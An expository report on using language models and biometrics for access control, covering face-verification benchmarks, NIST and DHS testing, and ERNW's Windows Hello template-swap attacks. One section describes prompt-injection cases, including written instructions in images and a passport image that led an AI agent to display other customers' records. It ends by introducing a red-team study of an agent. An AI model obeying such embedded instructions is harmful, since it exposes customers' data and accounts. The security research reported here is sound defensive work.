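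An operator that stores credentials can also require an exact match. Dongol analyses a support desk where a model is given a customer's email and the correct credential, and decides whether the email contains it. The desk is secure if an email has no more power than it would under a correct comparison. This holds exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials, which nobody can guarantee. In Dongol's alternative, the model extracts a credential from the email without being given the correct one, and ordinary software compares the two. A persuasive email may still cause the model to make an error, but it cannot pass unless the extracted credential is correct.

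## Language models used to compare faces and other biometric data

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. Ana's bank could use one instead of a face recognition network. It would store her enrolment photo, show the model that photo and a new one, and ask whether both show the same person. The model would reply with a word or a number. The bank would have an enrolled reference, which a chat assistant may lack.

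### Accuracy on pairs of photos

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 openly available models this yes-or-no question. Each dataset supplied 6,000 pairs of photos, half of the same person and half of different people, so guessing would score about 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, the language model with the highest average score, with a specialised face recognition network.

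| Dataset | Main difficulty | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary variation in photos from the web | 93.28% | 99.83% |
| CFP-FP | One frontal view and one profile | 86.93% | 98.27% |
| CPLFW | Large differences in pose | 75.28% | 92.08% |
| CALFW | Differences in age | 71.95% | 95.45% |
| AgeDB | Age gaps of up to 30 years | 66.03% | 98.28% |

Thirteen of the 27 models scored below 56% on LFW, the easiest of these datasets. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.32% on LFW with 32 billion parameters and 89.48% with 7 billion. The datasets' licences ruled out commercial models, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

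On another dataset, RFW, the specialised network averaged 98.4% and the best language model 69.5%. This gap may be exaggerated, because RFW's photos come from the same collection as the network's training data. But a second specialised network, trained on synthetic faces, still scored 83.4%.

Training a language model on faces can make it better at comparing them. In *Vision-Language Model-Based Face Verification for Preventing Unauthorized Access*, Lim and Yoon (2025) designed a system that compares people on security camera footage with photos of authorised staff. They trained four models on pairs of faces, and the best scored 97.32% on the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) benchmark, up from 95.42% before this training.

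The wording of the request mattered more than the training. One of the trained models, InternVL3-8B, scored 63.22% with a simple request to compare the faces and 96.03% with detailed steps. Lim and Yoon chose the best wording by its score on LFW itself, so the 97.32% is probably slightly too high.

### From accuracy to false matches

An accuracy of 97.32% means 268 errors in 10,000 comparisons. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 268 errors include both false matches and false non-matches.

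Since half of the pairs in LFW show the same person, the error rate is the average of the two kinds:

(FMR + FNMR) / 2 = 2.68%.

The false match rate (FMR) could therefore be anything from zero to 5.36%. The system would wrongly accept 268 strangers in 10,000 if the two rates were equal, and 536 if every error were a false match. Lim and Yoon do not report the two rates separately. They acknowledge they still need to run standard biometric measurements and compare their system with specialised networks.

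Even if a language model made no false matches in 3,000 comparisons between different people, testers could be 95% confident only that its false match rate (FMR) was below about 1 in 1,000. The specialised network's 99.83% score has the same limitation, although its makers can easily test it on far more pairs.

A yes-or-no answer also gives the operator no threshold to raise. Asking for a score solves this only if the model's scores are varied enough. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. One model used only two different scores. Only four models gave scores fine enough to set a false match rate of 0.1%, which is still ten times NIST's maximum.

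Öztürk and colleagues' best model, FaceLLM-8B, had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of 5.13% on one dataset and 29.46% on RFW. They attribute the difference to the number of pictures per person. The first dataset had about 20 on average, so the researchers could average many comparisons, while RFW had about four.

A model can have the same equal error rate on two datasets but perform very differently on them at a strict threshold. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026), models compared ordinary photos with near-infrared ones, like those Windows Hello takes. Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.90% on each of two datasets. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of strangers, it accepted 85.7% of matching pairs in one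 dataset and 35.1% in the other. The result at a strict threshold depends on the few strangers who receive very high scores, and the equal error rate reflects little about them. Two specialised networks accepted at least 99.8% of matching pairs at the same 1% false-acceptance rate.

Some newer results favour language models. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) used 200,000 pairs from LFW, enough to roughly measure performance at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Two language models each gave a score and an explanation, and a third examined these and the photos before deciding. This combination was more accurate than the specialised networks.

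The comparison may have favoured the language models, because they received whole photos while the specialised networks received small pictures cropped to the face. Estrada-Real and colleagues told the models to ignore backgrounds and clothing, but cite earlier work in which such models did better with less cropping, perhaps because of the context. A shared background could help match two photos of a politician at the same event, but it would not help tell people apart at an office door, where everyone has the same background. The experiment also used only LFW, so it does not show whether the advantage would hold for photos taken 30 years apart.

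### Behavioural measurements turned into text

A language model can also judge biometric data from a text summary instead of an image. In *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026), people identify themselves by blowing at their phone's microphone in a personal pattern for five seconds. Ordinary software compares the recording with the user's enrolled data in seven respects, such as the number of blows, the gaps between them and the loudness. It rates each similarity with either a label from "very good" to "bad" or a score from 0 to 100. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, reads these ratings and answers "accept" or "reject" with a reason.

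Halim and colleagues collected ten recordings from each of 50 people. The table gives their main results, with a baseline that used no language model.

| System | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted impostors | Wrongly rejected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.09% | 0.13% | 43.64% |
| Language model with labels | 99.46% | 0.21% | 18.27% |
| Language model with scores | 99.38% | 0.38% | 13.80% |

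The baseline was 99.09% accurate even though it rejected more than 40% of legitimate attempts. This was possible because only 2,250 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 recordings, or 1.8%, came from the same person. A system that rejected every pair would be 98.2% accurate.

Adding the language model greatly reduced wrongful rejections but let in more impostors. Its lower rate of 0.21% is still 21 in 10,000. The experiment cannot show that the language model's reasoning caused the improvement, because the baseline used only one of the seven similarities. A simple formula that combined all seven might have done as well or better, and it would have been much faster than Phi-3 Mini, which took about 8 to 12 seconds per decision on a laptop.

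The impostors in this test were other participants blowing in their own way. Halim and colleagues argue that *LABBA* resists imitation, replayed recordings and synthetic sound, but they did not test these attacks. Their argument about prompt injection is stronger because ordinary software writes everything the model reads. An attacker at the microphone can alter the similarity values but cannot add a sentence to the prompt. The model could still judge the same values inconsistently, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

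### Fake and morphed faces

A system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person will probably accept a good photo of an enrolled user held up to the camera, because the photo does show that user. It therefore needs presentation attack detection, which checks whether the face is real, as much as an ordinary face matcher does. An operator might be tempted to use the same language model for that check.

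Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, tested whether 16 openly available models could tell fake faces from real ones without special training for the task. The error rate was the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected, so guessing would give 50%. The best model's error rate on printed photos and screens was 31.1% across four datasets. InternVL3-8B's was 9.2% on one dataset but 47.3% on another, so a company could not rely on a good result from a single test.

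Training improves detection considerably. Models that the same researchers trained specifically to find fakes matched or beat the best existing detectors on unfamiliar datasets. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MS-MFAD* that their trained detector lost only 3.2% in accuracy when attackers knew its internal workings. The poor results above therefore apply to general-purpose models used without further training, not to every detector built from a language model.

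Morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture, were somewhat easier to detect for models without special training. The best model had an average error of 19.4% in Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' test. However, *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as competitive.

*Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shekhawat, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on two commercial models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers showed each model a genuine photo of a person beside either another genuine photo or a morph. They asked whether the two pictures showed the same person and whether the second was a morph. They repeated each request three times and counted the second picture as a morph if any answer identified it as one. The test had 50 genuine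 pairs and 50 pairs for each of three morphing methods.

| Error | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Missed morphs that blend matching facial landmarks | 43% | 8% |
| Missed morphs from a diffusion model | 7% | 6% |
| Missed morphs from a generative adversarial network | 0% | 13% |
| Genuine photos wrongly flagged | 0% | 38% |

The two generative methods use neural networks to create the blended face. ChatGPT-4o's zero error rates are weaker evidence than they appear, since no errors in 50 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Both models are now old.

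The models were instructed not to refuse, but ChatGPT-4o often replied that it could not compare the faces. Gemini failed to answer only twice. Some answers changed between attempts. For one pair, ChatGPT-4o first said that the pictures showed the same person and that the second picture was not a morph, then reversed both answers, and finally declined to judge. An access system that rejects the user when the model refuses may lock out legitimate customers, while one that asks again until it gets an answer gives an impostor extra chances.

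The models sometimes labeled a picture both "the same person" and "morphed". Both labels can be reasonable, because a morph of two people partly shows each of them, though Shekhawat and colleagues treat the pair as a contradiction. Software that uses only the first label might accept the picture and grant access to the account.

### Written instructions inside an image

A model that reads images may also read any words in them, so if somebody held up a sign telling it to report a match, it might obey. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* warns in general terms that combining images and text creates new ways to attack face verification. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of written instructions in face verification, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

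Misleading text in a picture can cause a model to misidentify what the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a handwritten label on an object made the model CLIP identify the object as whatever was written on the label. It also cites a test of 99 models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when misleading text appeared in the picture. In *QuISE* (2026), researchers altered the text in 600 such pictures and found that its meaning mattered more than its appearance, so blurring the words or changing the font would be a weak defence.

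Those labels contained false information but no instructions. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues hid instructions in ordinary photographs. GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old, followed the instructions in 64% of attempts with the most successful setup.

*Nearly Solved?* (2024) describes the closest test on faces, in which GPT-4o judged whether pictures of faces were deepfakes. Adding faint text that resembled the image's source filename changed the verdict in the attacker's favour in 6.64% of cases. In some of these cases, GPT-4o's explanation stated that there was no evidence of manipulation and did not mention the text, so an operator who read only the explanations would not have found the cause.

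Companies that check customers' identity documents face a similar problem. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions inside a passport image. An AI agent that processed the passport followed the instructions and displayed other customers' records. The demonstration involved reading a document, not comparing faces. The researchers ran 2,600 automated tests on 13 models, but the published summary gives no success rate.

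These experiments make it likely that written instructions would sometimes work on a language model that compares faces, but they cannot show how often. Such a model would then be vulnerable to attacks on face recognition as well as attacks on language models, and the same written instruction might work on many customers' accounts. An ordinary face recognition network may react to writing as a visual pattern, but it has not learned to follow instructions and can output only a template.

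Cropping the picture to the face, as Lim and Yoon do, would remove a sign held beside the head but not words written on the forehead or a mask. It would also remove the surroundings, which may have helped the language models in the test by Estrada-Real and colleagues.

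## Standardised tests and official requirements

A standardised test gives every product the same task and counts errors in the same way, so buyers can compare products without relying on the sellers. A standards body can also turn the test's measures into requirements by setting a maximum error rate, and assessors then check individual services against it. NIST did this for biometrics in its authentication guidelines of July 2025.

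### NIST's rules for biometrics

The guidelines apply to people who log in to US government systems over a network. They do not cover entry to buildings. Other organisations, such as Ana's bank, may adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Temoshok and colleagues recommend the limit on accepted fakes but do not require it.

| Subject | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | Required |
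| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
| Presentation attack detection (PAD) | Must be present for faces | Required |
| Fakes accepted in testing | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Consecutive failures before a delay | 5, or 10 with adequate PAD | Required |
| Consecutive failures before biometrics are disabled | 50, or 100 with PAD | Required |
| Voice comparison | Not allowed | Required |
| Physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key | Must accompany the biometric | Required |
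| Login option without biometrics | Must always be available | Required |
| Comparison on the user's own device | Preferred to a central server | Recommended |

The main security reasons for these restrictions are that the false match rate (FMR) does not account for active impersonation and that a face is not a secret. Temoshok and colleagues also mention privacy and the difficulty of revoking a stolen biometric. Some template protection methods let a service revoke a template much as it would a password, but few are available.

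PAD is meant to catch an impostor who holds up a photo of Ana. If it fails, the attacker still needs her physical authenticator. This second barrier matters because, if the system accepted 7% of fakes and the tries were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting a fake accepted within the ten tries allowed before a delay. The limits on attempts apply only to consecutive failures, so they would stop a thief who kept trying, but perhaps not a relative who borrowed Ana's phone for a few attempts between her own successful logins.

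A camera may capture a user's face when the user does not mean to log in. NIST therefore requires an explicit action, such as tapping a button, wherever a service needs evidence of intent. Unlocking a phone does not count as using the biometric to log in, although the user may use the same face for both.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned NIST's guidelines into more specific criteria that assessors can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Services certified under the previous version can wait until their next assessment, and assessments take place every three years. A service with a valid certificate therefore may not meet the 2025 rules.

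### Matching selfies to identity documents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally at a test facility in Maryland. The first phase covered comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document, which banks do when somebody opens an account from home. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers took part. That many people can form about 1.3 million different pairs, enough to look for errors as rare as 1 in 10,000, although pairs that share a person are not independent.

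DHS set minimum standards and stricter goals. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Some failed before comparing any faces because they could not properly crop the photo from the document.

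False matches were more common between demographically similar people. The median system's false match rate was 11 times higher for these pairs, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs overall would wrongly match about 1 in 900 similar pairs. The higher rate is more relevant to fraud, because a thief who can choose among several stolen identity documents would pick one belonging to a person of the same sex and a similar age.

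The vendor Shufti met all the goals and reported an overall false match rate below 1 in 10,000. For demographically similar pairs, it reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts, or 2 in 10,000. Paravision said it was the only vendor to stay below 1 in 10,000 for similar pairs while meeting every other goal.

DHS published the results under code names, and these two companies identified themselves. Only vendors with good results have an obvious reason to do this, so a bank can learn which products did well but not whether its own supplier was among the three that rejected most genuine pairs.

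### Detecting photos, screens and masks

PAD can also make two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as fake. A detector that classified every presentation as fake would have an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%, so neither figure is informative without the other.

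NIST's 7% recommendation uses a third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which applies to the whole system. To get in, a fake must pass the detector and also match the victim:

IAPAR = APCER × share of undetected fakes that match.

If a detector missed 20% of masks and the matcher accepted 30% of those, the IAPAR would be 6%, within NIST's recommendation despite the weak detector. But a sharp photo of Ana would nearly always match, so the IAPAR for such photos would be close to the APCER.

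The rally's third phase tested six active systems, which require users to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive systems, which analyse the images without requiring any action. The active test covered the whole process with real users, while the passive test used previously collected samples, so comparisons between the two groups are only approximate.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one met it for detecting fakes, with two others close. Of the six active systems, two met the standard for genuine users and three met it for detecting fakes. Some vendors of passive systems may have chosen settings that favour convenience. If so, stricter settings would catch more fakes but also reject more genuine users.

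| System | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole transaction |
| PAD-A 2, active | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

Paravision and Idemia met all the minimum standards. PAD-A 2 stopped every fake but narrowly missed the 5% standard for genuine users. Another active system performed worst of the six in every category.

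The average can also hide differences between users. Paravision says that DHS found higher error rates among older users in some active systems. Biometric Update reported that error rates also varied significantly between phones in an earlier DHS demonstration. One system there had an error rate of 88% on screens and printed photos, compared with a median of 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. A statement that a product "has liveness detection" is therefore of little use to a buyer without test results.

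DHS intends the rally to inform standards and certification (Intelligence Community News, *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*). In September 2026 it extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). It also invited organisations to share deepfake data (Newsroom America, 2026). The new round has harder datasets and benchmarks for deepfake detection, and DHS plans to name the vendors in the round after that (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). Publishing the names would let buyers see how each vendor performed, including those with poor results.

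### Camera-feed injection

A deepfake shown to a camera on a screen is a presentation attack, but an attacker can also bypass the camera and inject the deepfake directly into the video feed. NIST recommends that services check the integrity of the camera and its device, for example through signed information from the device. If a central server compares the faces, the service must authenticate the camera or device before capture and protect the connection.

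The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 describes how to test resistance to injection attacks. It distinguishes the false media, such as a deepfake video, from the injection method, such as a virtual camera that the computer treats as a real one. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, describes three levels of evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international successor, uses the same numbers of attacks and adds the time an evaluator should spend.

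| Level | Kinds of false media | Injection methods | Evaluation time in the ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | 2–3 days, or self-assessment |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

A company can therefore reach the basic level by declaring that it meets the technical requirements, without anybody attacking its product. At the two higher levels, the evaluator must include attacks that the product's security documents do not directly list. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare only for the test.

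Under the ISO/IEC draft, an evaluator identifies a vulnerability when an attack succeeds, and shows that it is exploitable by repeating the attack successfully at least once. The evaluation does not produce an acceptance rate for attacks. The evaluator scores the attack by its difficulty, and an attack harder than the level of the evaluation does not count against the product. A product could therefore pass at the substantial level even if the evaluator had found a successful attack of high difficulty.

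The evaluator also checks that the product accepts genuine users. The draft suggests that rejecting more than 15% of them, for instance, would rule out a positive result. DHS allowed 5% in its PAD test.

Passing an injection attack detection test covers only one part of a biometric system. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the European specification, excludes masks and other presentation attacks, attacks on later parts of the system, and the cryptographic hardware that may protect the camera. The ISO/IEC draft therefore strongly recommends a separate presentation attack detection (PAD) assessment for complete products. CEN (2026) describes a broader European method for evaluating biometric products, with requirements tailored to each application.

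The result may also apply to only one version of a product. Biometric Update mentions that Identomat obtained a high-level certificate for its iOS software. A web version would need its own evaluation, because developers have less control over the camera in a browser than in a mobile app. Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia's product blocked every attack in another evaluation, which covered 15 kinds. This is useful evidence, but it does not show how the product would perform against other kinds of attack.

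NIST is still working on how to measure these defences. In April 2026 it sought a researcher to evaluate and improve measurements of real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention, according to Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026). Current detectors perform 45–50% worse when conditions change, according to NIST's *GenAI* project, which evaluates deepfake detectors for forensic use.

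### How match scores change as people age

Tests of matching and PAD usually cover a short period, but an enrolled face may stay in use for years. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and a nearby university have been photographing the same people repeatedly since June 2022. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,476 frontal photos taken in a studio with fixed lighting, comparing each person's later photos with the first using two commercial and three open-source algorithms.

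The table shows how far one commercial algorithm's scores fell below its score for the first photo compared with itself. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Year after first photo | Comparisons | Mean drop | Median drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,333 | 0.0093 | 0.0094 | 0.0652 |
| Second | 475 | 0.0149 | 0.0128 | 0.0691 |
| Third | 264 | 0.0155 | 0.0143 | 0.0543 |

The table probably overstates the effect of time. At least a quarter of the first-year comparisons show no drop, apparently because they include first photos compared with themselves. Without these, the mean first-year drop would be at least 0.012, and the further drop by the third year would be only about 0.003. Short-term fluctuations were larger than the long-term change.

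Even the largest drop was much too small to cause a rejection at the threshold of 0.755, which Schulz and colleagues consider realistic. Scores from the open-source algorithms declined more. The researchers recommend periodic re-enrolment and write that the decline supports current European rules on renewing identity cards. Their conclusion about the renewal rules extrapolates from a trend of less than three years in a group with an average age of about 31.

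Camera angle had a far greater effect. The commercial algorithm rejected 17% of photos taken from 45° below the face, mostly because it could not compute a template from them. These photos were taken at the same time as the frontal ones, so ageing did not cause the rejections.

The study also shows that an algorithm with an excellent average false match rate can still have a serious weakness. At the same threshold, the algorithm made 24 false matches in about 6.1 million comparisons between different people, or roughly 1 in 250,000, which is 25 times better than NIST requires. But all 24 were between identical twins, whose average score was 0.964, so the average false match rate is almost useless for judging the main risk to somebody with an identical twin.

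Ageing is mostly an inconvenience, because it makes the system more likely to reject the right person. It becomes a security problem if an operator compensates by lowering the match threshold or by updating templates automatically, which gives an attacker a chance to poison them. NIST allows automatic updates but requires a limit on how long they may continue.

### Tests and rules for language-model gates

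Neither NIST's authentication guidelines nor the European injection specification provides a test or a maximum error rate for a language model that decides on access. The guidelines recognise authenticators such as passwords, one-time codes, separate devices and cryptographic keys, but not a model's assessment that a customer is telling the truth. Under the guidelines, Ana's bank could let a chat assistant ask her for a code, but ordinary software would have to check it. If she could not authenticate, the bank would have to use a defined recovery procedure.

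NIST's guidelines cover only authentication, so they do not limit how often a model may wrongly approve a request from someone whose identity is already established. But a language model that compares faces would be a biometric system and would have to meet the same limits as any other. Many such models would fail before their accuracy was tested, because NIST requires a fixed threshold and a model that outputs only "yes" or "no" does not have one.

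Research benchmarks such as Tensor Trust and SudoBench partly serve as standardised tests, because they present the same problems to several models and check both security and usefulness. But they have no official pass mark, and they test models in an artificial setting, whereas the DHS rally tests products that companies submit. The security of a real access control system also depends on the operator's instructions, the tools the model can use and the software that checks its decisions.

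A fixed set of text attacks also becomes outdated faster than a fixed set of masks. Making a new mask takes materials and time, whereas an attacker can ask another language model to reword a message in thousands of ways. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train a model on its attacks, deliberately or by accident. The model may then resist those attacks without being much better at resisting new ones. GPT-5-Mini, for example, resisted the old Tensor Trust attacks more often than attacks that people adapted to it.

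Tests with physical fakes can become outdated too. Infrared cameras seemed safe from faces shown on screens until *Red Bleed* demonstrated a screen that is visible in infrared. Deepfakes are computer files, so they can be changed almost as easily as text, which helps explain why DHS is introducing harder datasets and recurring tests. But a printed photo from an old test is still a realistic attack, because paper and ink have hardly changed.

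Systems that use language models also change more often. A company may replace its model several times in the three years between Kantara assessments, or edit the model's instructions in an afternoon. Either change can make old attacks fail and new ones succeed.

The injection tests offer a partial template for testing language-model gates, because they give skilled evaluators a fixed time to find working attacks. The rule about repeating an attack would need adjusting for models that answer inconsistently. If a message worked one time in ten, an evaluator would need 29 further tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again. Repeating attacks is easy with text, since a laboratory could rerun thousands of messages overnight after every update, while a new round of mask tests would require volunteers, phones and fresh masks.

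## Security studies of products and live agents

Certification tests mostly check a product against types of attack that a standard already describes, whereas security researchers can spend months looking for any assumption that fails in one system. In 2025, the German security company ERNW published attacks on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's password-free login for organisations, in a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos* described how one of its researchers impersonated the owner of a language-model agent. Both groups had permission to test, and neither needed a fake face or a stolen password.

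### How a face releases a key

The business version of Windows Hello logs employees in to their organisation's network as well as their computer. Suppose Ben works at Ana's bank and enrols his face on his work laptop. The laptop creates a private key for him and protects it with its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can sign data without revealing the key. The bank's login server receives the matching public key.

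Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a post on ERNW's research blog, breaks a face login into 15 steps. In outline:

1. The camera captures Ben's face.
2. Windows checks for signs of a fake and compares the face with the templates enrolled on the laptop.
3. If a template matches, Windows reads the account identifier stored with it and issues a ticket for that account.
4. The ticket unlocks stored data that lets the TPM use the account's private key.
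5. The TPM produces a signature, and the login server checks it.

The server verifies the signature exactly, but it never receives Ben's face or template. A valid signature proves only that the laptop used Ben's key, so the server has to trust that the laptop used it for the right person. NIST prefers this kind of on-device comparison, but whoever controls the device may also control the enrolled reference.

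When Ben logs in with a password, the password is part of the cryptographic calculation, so the laptop cannot complete the login without it. His face is not part of the calculation and only determines whether the laptop uses a key it already holds. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*, in an instalment subtitled "The Face Swap", calls this a loose coupling between recognising the user and authenticating them.

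### Changing whose face the system expects

The laptop keeps a database with one record per enrolled user, and each record holds an account identifier and an encrypted template. Windows must decrypt the templates before it can recognise anyone, and the user supplies no secret that could serve as a key, so everything needed to decrypt them is on the laptop. A local administrator, someone with full control of that one computer, can read and change the records. The database includes a checksum to reveal tampering, but the administrator can replace that too.

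ERNW's first attack, Face Swap, used a computer on which a local administrator and an ordinary network user had both enrolled. The researchers exchanged the account identifiers in the two users' records. Each user could then log in to the other's account with their own face.

The second attack, Faceplant, replaces the template itself. According to the Faceplant instalment of Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*, the attacker can enrol on any computer with Windows Hello and transfer the resulting template to the victim's record on the target machine. The attacker then logs in to the network as the victim by looking at the camera.

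TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw Windows Hello* notes that neither attack deceives the camera. The face is real and live, so presentation attack detection (PAD) correctly accepts it. The matcher correctly finds that the face resembles the stored template, and the TPM's signature is valid. Only the link between the template and the account holder is false. A lower false match rate would not stop either attack, because the system is matching the attacker with the attacker's own template.

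Earlier attacks on Windows Hello mostly supplied a false image. In 2017, for example, researchers at the company SySS got past it with a paper printout. ERNW's attacks target the stored templates, point 6 in Ratha and colleagues' map of a biometric system. They are more direct than poisoning a template through gradual updates, but the victim is more likely to notice them. Ben's face would open somebody else's account after Face Swap, and it would presumably stop working after Faceplant because his own template would be gone.

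### What a local administrator gains

This attacker has local administrator access, and so can already install software on the computer and read most of its files. The attacker need not be a member of staff, because someone could obtain an administrator's credentials through malware, as CISO2CISO notes.

The attacks matter because someone who controls one laptop does not normally control other people's network accounts. In *Windows Hello for Business*, the slides of ERNW's first talk on the subject, David and Oßwald (2025) warn that a local administrator could at worst become a domain administrator, who controls the organisation's whole network. This could happen only if a domain administrator had enrolled on the same computer, since the attacks reach only accounts enrolled there. According to Fame Systems, a German IT company, the BSI therefore recommends registering only one Windows Hello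 user per device. Fame Systems adds that the product remains effective against phishing and ordinary credential theft.

In 2024, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that a local administrator could also decrypt the data that protects other users' login keys and authenticate as any of them without using a face. Securing the template database alone would not have stopped this attack.

ERNW reported Face Swap to Microsoft but did not expect a fix. The attack has several preconditions, Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved, and it already offered an optional protection, Enhanced Sign-in Security.

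The vulnerability has no simple fix. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentions storing the biometric data in the TPM as a possible fix, but ERNW's researchers argue that this would add little, because Windows would still have to retrieve the templates without a secret from the user, and an administrator could do the same. The only real solution they see within this design is to derive a key from the face itself, so that the wrong face yields the wrong key. Researchers have worked on such methods for years, but using them here would mean rebuilding much of the system.

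### Enhanced Sign-in Security

Enhanced Sign-in Security does not use the face in its cryptography, but it moves the matching to memory that administrators cannot access. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, reserves a region of memory that the rest of Windows cannot access. The camera writes images directly to this region, where isolated software compares the faces. Only that software has the keys to the stored templates, and it signals the TPM over a protected connection when a face has matched.

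This blocks ERNW's attacks, but many computers cannot use it. It needs a compatible infrared camera, specific chipsets and suitable firmware from the manufacturer. In June 2025, David and Oßwald noted that new ThinkPad laptops with AMD processors did not support it. Microsoft turns it on by default in its Copilot+ PCs, although some of these have no compatible built-in sensor.

Compatible computers may also run without the protection. It does not work with external cameras, and Windows lets users switch it off to sign in with one. On a computer with several users, where an attacker has the most accounts to choose from, the weakest setting applies to everyone. When an administrator turns the protection on, everyone has to enrol again, which should remove any template an attacker planted.

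For computers without Enhanced Sign-in Security, David and Oßwald suggest allowing only PINs. Unlike a face, a PIN contributes to the cryptographic key, so an administrator cannot simply substitute another one. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* that the BSI concluded a long PIN can be safer than biometrics when this protection is off.

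The length of a Windows PIN matters more than it used to. Windows normally limits how many PINs someone can try, but *Windows Hello and BitLocker PIN Lockout Bypass* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that researchers bypassed the limit on some PCs to which they had physical access. Without the limit, an attacker who could make one guess a second would need about 12 days to try every six-digit PIN and over 300 years to try every ten-digit PIN. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin now recommend longer PINs, according to idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026).

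Microsoft has since made changes to Windows Hello that are relevant to these attacks, though it does not present them as a response to ERNW. It announced in *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (2026) that users must enter their PIN after a restart before they can use their face or fingerprint. A planted template alone might then be useless right after a restart, but it could still work for later unlocks. New event logs will also record whether somebody unlocked a device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. An administrator investigating Faceplant would see only a normal face login in Ben's name, which would look suspicious if Ben always used his PIN or was on holiday.

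### Weaknesses at enrolment

The BSI published ERNW's full report of about 170 pages in July 2026, according to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). The report covers the 2021 long-term edition of Windows 10 Enterprise and includes some tests in front of the camera. SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) summarises these tests.

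In one test, the researchers enrolled a facial mask and then logged in with it. PAD accepted the mask both times, but the test does not show that a mask made to look like Ben would match a template of his real face. In another test, people enrolled while wearing accessories such as scarves and glasses, and the system later accepted a different person. A reference can therefore be poor from the start, even if nobody tampers with it. An organisation could reduce this risk by supervising enrolment.

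### An impostor with the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers tried over two weeks to break an agent called Ash and five similar agents. Ash used the language model Kimi K2.5 and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging services, stored files and software tools. It had its own computer in an isolated environment, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. It was supposed to take privileged instructions only from its owner, Chris.

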